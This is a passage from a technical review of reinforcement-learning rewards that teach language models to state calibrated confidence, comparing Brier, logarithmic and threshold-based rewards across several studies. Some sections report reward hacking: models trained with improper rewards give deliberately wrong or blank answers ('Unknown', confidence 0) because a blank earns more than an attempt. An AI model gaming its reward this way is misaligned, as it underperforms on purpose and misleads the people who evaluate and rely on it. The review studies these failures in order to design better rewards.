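The logarithmic term also penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If eight responses all state a confidence of 0.999 and one is wrong, the wrong response has an advantage of −1.75 under z plus the Brier term and −6.92 under z plus the logarithmic term, before any division by the standard deviation. It therefore affects the update about four times as much under the logarithmic term. If the grader marked a right answer wrong, the update is equally large and in the wrong direction.

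The repair removes most of this difference. With a bonus of 1, a weight of 1/ln 202 and clipping at 1/203, the logarithmic reward also runs from almost exactly −1 to 1, and the wrong response has an advantage of −1.75, the same as under Brier. The two rewards still differ in the confidence levels at which they give the strongest incentive to change.

Suppose a model always solves a certain kind of problem, but the grader rejects 1% of right answers. Both rewards are highest at q = 0.99. The repaired logarithmic reward pushes the model down to 0.99 nearly ten times as hard as the Brier term does, so the model is more likely to learn the grader's mistakes. If the 1% were the model's own mistakes, the stronger push would be an advantage. The choice of score matters less when graders are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a checker that rejected about 10% of right answers, and at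 q = 0.9 the two rewards push about equally hard.

The main argument for the logarithmic score is that it distinguishes 0.99 from 0.999. Forecasters of rare events have long debated this. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an event with a true probability of 0.001. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 does better than any forecast above 0.002, because only the absolute distance from the true probability counts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0 has an infinite expected loss.

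The same holds for a model whose answers are right 99.9% of the time. The Brier term gives it a higher expected reward for claiming certainty than for stating 0.997, although claiming certainty rules out errors entirely and stating 0.997 only triples their rate. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that nobody should use the score to calibrate forecasts, since it encourages probabilities that are too close to zero. This is a fair criticism of how the score ranks forecasts that are slightly wrong, and a model in training nearly always states numbers that are slightly wrong. It goes too far as a criticism of the incentive, because stating the true probability still gets the highest expected reward. The earthquake paper is more moderate and suggests that Brier may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

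The distinction between very high confidences matters little for a model that gets 60% of its questions right, since few of its honest confidences would be near 0.99. It matters more in software that accepts answers unchecked, and there the trainer has to consider it when choosing the clipping constant. Clipping at 1/203 treats 0.999 as 0.995, which removes much of the distinction. Clipping at 0.001 keeps it but requires a bonus of 6.9 instead of 5.3, or a weight of 0.145 instead of 0.19.

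Software rarely needs as much precision for confidences near 0 as for those near 1, because it would reject an answer with a confidence of 0.01 as readily as one with 0.001. A reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one suits this need. Its incentive to correct the stated confidence is 50 times as strong as the Brier term's at q = 0.99, and half as strong near q = 0. q must still be capped just below 1 to keep the reward finite, but no bonus for right answers is needed to keep a model from gaining by answering wrongly.

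## Training with correctness plus a Brier term

Damani and colleagues released RLCR in July 2025, published it at ICLR 2026 and revised the paper in May 2026. They proved which behaviour maximises the reward z − (q − z)², but only experiments can show how close training gets to it. Several other groups have since repeated the training.

### How the runs worked

Damani and colleagues started their main runs from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The base version has learned to predict text but is poor at following instructions. For each question, the model wrote 32 responses, and GRPO compared their rewards without the usual division by the standard deviation. The researchers did not penalize the model for drifting from its starting version.

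Each response had four tagged parts, in this order: reasoning, answer, analysis and confidence. For HotpotQA, the model was prompted to list in the analysis specific places where its solution could be wrong, without trying to fix them. A format reward for including every tag in the right order had the same weight as the calibration term.

The correctness-only runs had tags only for the reasoning and the answer, so at test time the researchers added a sentence to each response asking for a confidence between 0 and 100.

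### Questions with the evidence removed

A HotpotQA question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. For training, Damani and colleagues made a version with 20,000 questions and eight paragraphs per question. A third of the questions kept both supporting paragraphs, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. The model often had to guess, and it could often tell from the paragraphs that information was missing.

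One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but all the supporting evidence has been removed. The remaining paragraphs only describe films he appeared in, many of them French or Italian. The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, and wrote in its analysis that nothing stated his nationality directly. The correctness-only model answered "American". The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching would mark both wrong.

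### Results on HotpotQA

The main test used 1,000 questions with both supporting paragraphs present. A second test used 500 new questions from the modified version.

| | Both present: right | ECE | AUROC | Modified: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 30.4% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| z alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 44.4% | 0.08 | 0.80 |

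RLCR was slightly less accurate than correctness-only training on both tests, but the differences were well within the margins of error of about three and four percentage points.

The model trained only on correctness stated near-certainty almost every time, and its calibration error was 0.37. The RLCR model's error was 0.03, but stating a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would also have removed nearly all of the error.

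However, that constant would have a mean Brier score of 0.235 on the main test, where RLCR scored 0.21. On the modified questions, the best constant would score 0.247, and RLCR scored 0.19. So the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and it did this much better when missing paragraphs gave it a visible reason for doubt.

The probabilities that the correctness-only model gave to its answer tokens also helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average over each answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on the main test, slightly higher than RLCR's stated confidence. But these averages were far too high to take at face value, with a calibration error of 0.36.

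### Unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues then gave the models trained on HotpotQA six other tests, without further training:

| Test | Right: z alone | Right: RLCR | ECE: z alone | ECE: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (expert-written science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
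| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On average, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and accuracy was 2.3 points higher with RLCR. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the two maths tests. The untrained model got 46.8% of MATH-500 right, so RLCR mostly avoided a loss that correctness-only training caused.

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR was much worse calibrated than the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model gives near-certain confidence everywhere, which happens to fit a test on which it gets 91% right. RLCR's calibration errors on the easiest and hardest tests suggest that it had partly learned a confidence level suited to HotpotQA. If the errors on each test all lie in one direction, its average confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy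 was 91%.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder set of problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often still high on unfamiliar tasks. They also found on these tasks that when the model gave several rival answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1, although at most one answer could be right.

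Stated confidence helps when choosing among several answers. The researchers sampled several responses to each question and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence. Averaged over HotpotQA and six other tests, this was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

### Mathematics and separate classifiers

For maths, Damani and colleagues trained on their filtered Big-Math problems and averaged results over GSM8K, MATH-500 and new Big-Math problems. They compared RLCR with an approach that needs more compute, which leaves the correctness-only model unchanged and trains a second 7B model as a classifier. The classifier reads the question and the finished solution and predicts the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained one classifier with the logarithmic score and one with the Brier score, and the two performed equally well on maths.

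| | Right | ECE | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z alone, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| z alone, with either classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Plain RLCR matched the classifiers on calibration error but was clearly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. RLCR's average improvement in calibration error over correctness-only training came from the two harder datasets. On GSM8K, where about 90% of answers were right, calibration error was higher with RLCR (0.12) than with correctness-only training (0.05).

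The classifiers did less well elsewhere. On HotpotQA, their AUROC was 0.65 to 0.66, against 0.69 for RLCR. After training on HotpotQA, their AUROC on the six unfamiliar tests was 0.58 to 0.60, against 0.68 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR carries over better: the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve during training, and the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. They tested only the first directly.

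The researchers added the warm-up in the last row of the table because plain RLCR's written analyses on maths were generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems and had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of each without stating a confidence. They trained their model to imitate these examples before starting reinforcement learning, and its AUROC then equalled the classifiers'.

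The warm-up lowered accuracy on tasks other than maths to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number between the answer tags. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Separating the reward from the analysis

RLCR makes the reward depend on the stated confidence and has the model write an analysis before stating it. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model with a prompt to skip the analysis and the correctness-only model with a prompt to write one.

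| | Right | Average tokens | ECE | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| z alone with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| z alone | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward matters far more than the analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to examine its uncertainty barely lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA, whereas the RLCR model kept most of its advantage without the analysis and used less than half as many tokens. However, the RLCR model had written analyses throughout training, and the researchers removed them only at test time, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it never wrote one.

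Another experiment tested whether the analyses contain useful information. The researchers removed the stated confidences from RLCR's responses and trained classifiers to predict correctness from the remaining text. They trained other classifiers on the correctness-only model's responses, which have no analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better when the responses included an analysis. With 7 billion parameters, there was little difference. The analysis seems mostly to spell out doubts that a capable reader could infer from the solution itself.

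### Other starting models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from another family, and with the newer Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Reward | Right | ECE | AUROC | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | z alone | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2 | RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | z alone | 62.7% | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
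| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The accuracy results are similar to those before, but the confidence results on HotpotQA are weaker. OLMo-2's mean Brier score was 0.24, the same as it would have got by stating 0.61 confidence in every answer. Its low calibration error therefore reflects a better average level of confidence, since its stated confidence did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

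Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was wrong even on average. Its mean Brier score of 0.28 is worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. It did better on unfamiliar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.71. Wang and colleagues showed that Qwen3-8B strongly favours high numbers before any confidence training, and this run apparently did not fully remove this tendency.

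*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained with the same reward had calibration errors of 0.04 and 0.09 on two subsets of the modified HotpotQA questions.

### Independent reruns

Three other groups trained models with both RLCR and a correctness-only reward in 2026. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, followed the original setup most closely, using Big-Math or HotpotQA for training, but with eight responses per question instead of 32. Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, another collection of maths problems. The table gives results on tests similar to the training data:

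| Rerun | Model | Right: z alone | Right: RLCR | ECE: z alone | ECE: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee, maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 54.7% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Lee and Lee, maths | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, maths | Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
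| Wang and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Calibration error fell in every rerun, usually by half or more. It also fell on unfamiliar tasks wherever researchers measured it, for example from 0.52 to 0.31 in Wang and colleagues' run. The improvement appeared across different groups' code and model families, although its size varied a lot.

Accuracy was lower with RLCR in five of the six reruns. The largest loss, 7.4 points averaged over five equally weighted tests, was for a Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Five of those points come from one competition test with 40 problems, of which the correctness-only model solved 28 and the RLCR model 18. On the three larger tests, the loss was between one and five points.

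Ma and colleagues also found bigger drops in accuracy on some hard tests. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with correctness alone. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with correctness alone.

None of the smaller differences would mean much alone, but RLCR was less accurate in nine of the ten comparisons, counting the four by Damani and colleagues, with a median loss of 0.9 points. If the reward made no difference to accuracy, a result this lopsided against RLCR would occur by chance about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the comparisons share models and training data, but a small loss of accuracy still seems more likely than none.

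In their ICLR abstract, Damani and colleagues wrote that RLCR improves calibration "with no loss in accuracy". In the May 2026 revision they changed this to "while maintaining strong accuracy", which fits the results better.

Some of the loss may come from asking the model to state a confidence at all. Ma and colleagues' correctness-only model scored 60.4% when they took its confidence from token probabilities, but 57.4% when it had to write it as a number. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model dropped from 63.0% to 62.3% when they asked it for an analysis, which closed most of the gap to RLCR's 62.1%. RLCR's role as a baseline may also contribute, since all three groups were testing new methods against it or as additions to it and so had less reason to tune plain RLCR carefully.

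Accuracy was often higher with RLCR than with correctness-only training on tasks unlike the training data. Lee and Lee confirm that correctness-only training on HotpotQA can make a model worse at maths. Qwen2.5-7B solved 73% of GSM8K problems before training, 49% after correctness-only training and 66% after RLCR.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several runs that trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with a reward of correctness plus a Brier term and 32 responses per question. None of the runs changed the model's stated confidence. In the longest, which lasted 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, and they conclude only that calibration didn't come easily in their setting.

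The model had fairly little to gain there from lowering its confidence. Its average confidence was 0.92 and its accuracy was about 76%, so lowering every stated confidence by 0.16 would have raised the average reward by 0.16², or about 0.026. On the modified HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B started with a calibration error of 0.59, so the same kind of correction could have raised its average reward by as much as 0.35. It is much easier for a model to learn from an incentive more than ten times as large, and the missing paragraphs in those questions also clearly indicated when to lower confidence.

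## Other ways to set the payments for right and wrong answers

RLCR's reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which is nearly flat near zero. Raising an answer's success probability from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the expected reward under z alone, but only 0.0075 under RLCR. The rewards for individual responses also differ less. If eight responses all state q = 0.05 and one is right, its reward is only 0.10 higher than the others', compared with 1 higher under z alone.

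The slope of the honest value at p = 0 is f(0) − g(0), the *margin* between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer stated with zero confidence. RLCR's margin is zero, the smallest a jointly proper reward can have.

### Adding a margin

*The Confidence Dichotomy*, by Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, tries two ways to widen the margin. They trained models that search Wikipedia before answering, a setting in which overconfidence is severe. On quiz questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without search, its average confidence was 0.88 without search and 0.95 after training with it. (A tool for running code had the opposite effect on competition maths, lowering the figure from 0.97 to 0.87.)

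The first remedy is the Brier weight of 1/3 mentioned earlier, which gives a margin of 2/3. Going from p = 0.05 to 0.10 then adds 0.036. The second is a new reward with the payments

f(q) = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and g(q) = −β₂q².

Its margin is 1, but the reward isn't always proper. The slopes are 2β₁(1 − q) and −2β₂q, and they pass the test for properness only if β₁ = β₂. Otherwise the best number to state is

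q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

For example, if β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.33. Xuan and colleagues require only that both constants be positive.

When the constants are equal, the new reward turns out to be the first remedy on a different scale. It pays z plus β times RLCR's reward, which is the same as

(1 + β) · [z − (β/(1 + β)) · (q − z)²].

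Setting β = 1 is equivalent to using a Brier weight of 1/2 and doubling every payment. Setting β = 1/2 corresponds to a Brier weight of 1/3.

Xuan and colleagues trained three models with between three and seven billion parameters and tested each on three sets of questions. Averaging the nine results gives:

| Reward | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 44.0% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 33.8% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
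| Brier weight 1/3 | 44.3% | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Margin reward | 45.7% | 0.24 | 0.74 |

RLCR reduced accuracy by ten percentage points here, compared with a typical loss of about one point in the runs described earlier. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. Under RLCR, a badly overconfident model, as these models were at the start, can still get a higher reward by leaving an answer blank. The low calibration error is therefore partly misleading.

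Both remedies restored the accuracy but roughly doubled the calibration error. The margin reward gave higher accuracy and lower calibration error than the Brier weight of 1/3 in all nine comparisons. If the margin reward's constants were equal, its form doesn't explain the higher accuracy, because a Brier weight of 1/2 puts less emphasis on correctness than a weight of 1/3 does.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, tested both remedies without search tools, following the original RLCR setup with both constants set to 1. On maths, accuracy was 73.1% with RLCR, 71.8% with the weight of 1/3 and 72.0% with the margin reward. On HotpotQA, the figures in the same order were 86.1%, 85.8% and 87.0%. A margin seems to help mainly where plain RLCR loses accuracy.

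### Payments from thresholds

Another way to construct rewards starts from the people who use the answers. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t. A quiz can encourage this by paying 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer costs 4. An answer with success probability p earns on average

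p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t.

The model doesn't need to know the threshold. It can state q, and a program can pass on the answer if q is above t and decline otherwise. Now average the payment over many users, giving weight v(t) to those with threshold t. The program declines at every threshold above q, so only the thresholds below q contribute:

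f(q) = ∫₀^q v(t) dt

g(q) = −∫₀^q v(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

This reward is proper because reporting its honest confidence gives the model the best decision at every threshold. It also gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns 0, because the program never passes it on. An honest attempt reaches only users for whom its expected payment is positive, so it can't average less than 0.

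Different weights produce rewards that have already come up:

| Weight v(t) | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t) | 2q − q² | −q² |
| 1 | q | q + ln(1 − q) |
| 1/t | infinite | ln(1 − q) |

The first row is RLCR's reward. The second is the score Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues used to evaluate twelve models, all of which scored below zero on SimpleQA. A negative score means these users would on average have been better off if the model had never answered.

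The third row is an attempt at the logarithmic score. The payment for a wrong answer is correct, but the payment for a right answer is the integral of 1/t from 0, which diverges. Starting both integrals at a small number c instead gives ln(q/c) for a right answer and ln((1 − q)/(1 − c)) for a wrong one. This is the clipped logarithmic reward with the smallest bonus that makes it safe.

Tan and colleagues prove that every jointly proper reward with smooth f and g is a threshold average plus two constants, whose difference is the margin. A threshold average alone has a margin of zero, so its honest value always starts out flat. With v(t) = 1, raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.004 to the honest value, even less than under RLCR. The same increase in p adds 0.026 under the clipped logarithmic reward with c = 1/203 and payments from −1 to 1, because that reward weights low thresholds heavily.

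### Brier-like and logarithmic-like averages in training

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with two such averages. They first rescaled the rewards to keep the penalty finite as t approaches 1. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining earns 2t − 1. The best decision at each threshold stays the same, but mistakes at high thresholds now count for less.

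Averaging these rescaled payments evenly over all thresholds gives exactly RLCR's reward, whereas averaging the original payments evenly gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Treating all users equally doesn't determine a single reward, because the result also depends on the scale of the payments at each threshold.

The second reward weights thresholds in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)) and cuts off both ends. This emphasises users who want an answer to everything and users who tolerate almost no errors. It again gives the clipped logarithmic reward, which ranges from −1 to 1.

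They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on AIME 2024 and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Reward | AIME: right | AIME: error | AIME: AUROC | Beyond: right | Beyond: error | Beyond: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 70.5% | 0.223 | 0.877 | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Brier-like | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.955 | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
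| Logarithmic-like | 70.1% | 0.075 | 0.894 | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |

The Brier-like reward did better on most of these measures. The logarithmic-like reward did better on one that Wu, Liu and colleagues emphasise, which tracks how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a program withholds answers below a confidence threshold. On BeyondAIME, the logarithmic-like reward scored 1.10 on this measure and the Brier-like reward scored 0.80. The measure favours caution because it penalises withholding right answers only slightly.

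Surprisingly, the model trained on the logarithmic-like reward had the worse logarithmic score on BeyondAIME, with an average penalty of 0.72 compared with 0.53 for the other model. But the researchers trained it with GRPO, because its reward was more stable under that algorithm, and trained the other model with PPO, so the difference may come from the algorithm.

They also tested a confidence estimate that needs no confidence reward. PPO fits its value function by minimising a squared error, so the function's output at the last token can serve as an estimate of p. This estimate had a calibration error of only 0.061 on BeyondAIME, but it carried over less well to SimpleQA, where its error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the Brier-like reward.

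### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Before averaging over thresholds, Wu, Liu and colleagues told the model the threshold t and let it decide whether to answer. They drew a new t for each training example and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers had no penalty. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

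*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, this division gives each right response an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 9. The threshold affects the size of the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

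He and colleagues dropped the division and multiplied all payments by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged but limits the largest penalties. They raised b from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 1, the model again behaved almost the same at every threshold, so dropping the division wasn't enough by itself.

With both changes, Qwen3-4B refused about 19% of questions at t = 0.1 and 49% at t = 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

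At b = 1, the payments are 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Averaging them evenly over thresholds gives half of RLCR's reward, so the same average is a fair way to compare the two methods. He and colleagues turned RLCR's stated confidences into decisions with a simple cutoff at t:

| Model | RLCR: average payment | Threshold in prompt: average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.235 | 0.214 |
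| Qwen3-30B | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Neither method is clearly better. When the models had to answer every question, both methods were within one point of the accuracy of correctness-only training. RLCR has the practical advantage that a single response, with its stated confidence, can be used with any threshold. However, the RLCR model that He and colleagues examined wrote only multiples of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.12 and 0.18, for example, would accept the same answers.

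### Making one kind of misstatement cost more

RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues constructed two families of jointly proper rewards that don't. In each family, a positive parameter k controls how unequal the penalties are.

The families differ in the weight w(q) from the slope formula, which measures how strongly a reward corrects the stated confidence around q. In the "Overconfidence-k" family, w(q) is proportional to 1/(1 + kq). Correction is weakest near q = 1, so the reward penalizes overstated confidence less than understated confidence. In the "Underconfidence-k" family, w(q) is proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − q)), and the reward penalizes understated confidence less.

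As k approaches zero, both families approach RLCR's reward. As k grows, the first approaches z alone and the second approaches q and q + ln(1 − q). The expected losses for an answer with p = 0.5 show the difference:

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.7 | Loss from stating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| q and q + ln(1 − q) | 0.055 | 0.032 |

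Stating p is still optimal under all of them. The asymmetry matters only for a model that hasn't reached the optimum or can't judge p precisely.

Tan and colleagues trained three small models and compared their average confidence with their accuracy. In general, models were more overconfident when trained with rewards that tolerate overconfidence than with rewards that penalise it. This order held across models and datasets except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, a set of maths problems, where many responses broke the required format. On Big-Math, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident under z alone and slightly less so under Overconfidence-1000. It was well calibrated under both RLCR and the reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

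The same experiments also tested rewards that are not jointly proper. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B on questions that Tan and colleagues had sorted by difficulty:

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| z plus logarithmic term | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| z plus Brier term, weight 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
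| z plus logarithmic term, weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 31.7% | 53.2% | 62.5% | 20.7% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 32.8% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 20.1% |
| q and q + ln(1 − q) | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence that deliberately wrong answers occur in practice. On DeepMath, both rewards reduced accuracy to zero. On the modified HotpotQA questions, a Brier weight of 2 reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. The logarithmic term, which makes a blank earn more than an attempt over a wider range of questions, caused a larger drop. Some responses near the end of training read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

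Lowering the weight of the logarithmic term to 0.19 prevented the damage, and most of the jointly proper rewards stayed close to z alone. The exception was the reward in the last row, under which accuracy on easy DeepMath questions fell by 20 points. This may be because the reward heavily penalizes a model that starts out overconfident. A model that always wrote 0.96 would have to be right 70% of the time to earn more than a blank, compared with 48% under RLCR. But the same reward did little harm on HotpotQA, where the model was also often wrong, so this can't be the whole explanation.

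### Scoring answers against each other

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also found that models trained with RLCR-style rewards write few distinct confidence numbers, and they think this happens because each answer is scored separately. They measure *coverage at 5% risk*. Software accepts every answer above a confidence cutoff, and coverage is the largest share of answers it can accept while at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Using few distinct numbers can greatly reduce coverage. If a model writes 1.0 after half its answers and 6% of those are wrong, there may be no cutoff that meets the limit, and coverage would then be zero.

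They argue that existing rewards push confidence towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. This is true of each response, but among answers that the model can't tell apart, the pushes balance at p, the fraction that are right. Habits from before training and RLCR's small reward for precision better explain the coarse numbers. When p is 0.87, stating 0.9 instead lowers the expected reward by less than 0.001.

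Their method, CARE, pools 384 answers to several questions and sorts them by stated confidence. For each of several tolerated error rates, it finds the cutoff τ that accepts the most answers. Each answer then earns

(2z − 1) · sign(q − τ) · |q − τ|^m,

where m is a constant. With m = 2 and τ = 0.5, a right answer earns 0.04 at q = 0.7 and loses 0.04 at q = 0.3. A wrong answer earns the opposite.

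Two more reward terms encourage variety in the stated confidences. One is higher for confidences in parts of the scale where the pool has few values, and the other is higher for confidences that few other answers share. The full reward also includes a Brier term and terms for correctness and format.

After training on maths, coverage at 5% risk was 42.4%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR, and accuracy was 73.1% for both. On HotpotQA, coverage rose from 34.7% to 74.7%. The researchers then removed parts of the reward in the maths setting:

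| Reward | Coverage at 5% risk | Coverage at 10% risk | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| Without the Brier term | 40.3% | 55.8% | 73.9% |
| Without the cutoff payments | 16.3% | 33.3% | 72.4% |
| Without the payment for unused parts of the scale | 20.1% | 37.5% | 73.2% |

Dropping the Brier term did little harm and may have helped. On general-knowledge tests outside the training domain, accuracy was 56.5% without it and 53.6% with it. The rewards for variety account for much of the gain, since coverage reached 16.3% even without the cutoff rewards. The results also depend on the pool size. With 2,304 answers instead of 384, coverage at 5% risk was 28.7%, and with 32 it was zero.

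The cutoff payment isn't proper. For a given cutoff, its expected value is 2p − 1 times a quantity that rises with q, so the model does best to state 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. The payments for variety keep the stated confidences from all being near 0 or 1. Answers with the highest p gain most from a high q, so the spread-out confidences should still tend to rank the answers in order of p.

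A strict cutoff can also reward a wrong answer more than a right one. At τ = 0.9 and m = 2, a wrong answer with q = 0 earns 0.81 from the cutoff reward, while a right answer with q = 1 earns 0.01. The separate reward for correctness has to make up the difference, and accuracy held up in these runs.

Without the Brier term, nothing in the reward encourages the stated confidence to match the probability of being right. The confidence numbers can still rank answers well, but a user who needs probabilities would have to convert them. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues do this for existing models with isotonic regression, which uses a separate set of graded answers to fit a non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to accuracy.

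## How policy updates can miss the reward's optimum

A jointly proper reward determines which answers and confidences earn the most on average. But training updates the model using advantages calculated from a few sampled responses, rather than that average. Some common ways of calculating and applying these advantages move the model away from the optimum or make it stall before reaching it.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

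GRPO normally subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division can make policy updates miss the reward's optimum. This can happen when a model forecasts an event, because a single outcome decides the rewards of every response in the group.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.7 and the group has two responses, one stating 0.7 and the other 0.9. The Brier term pays them −0.09 and −0.01 if the event happens, and −0.49 and −0.81 if it doesn't. The response that states 0.9 then has these advantages:

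| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

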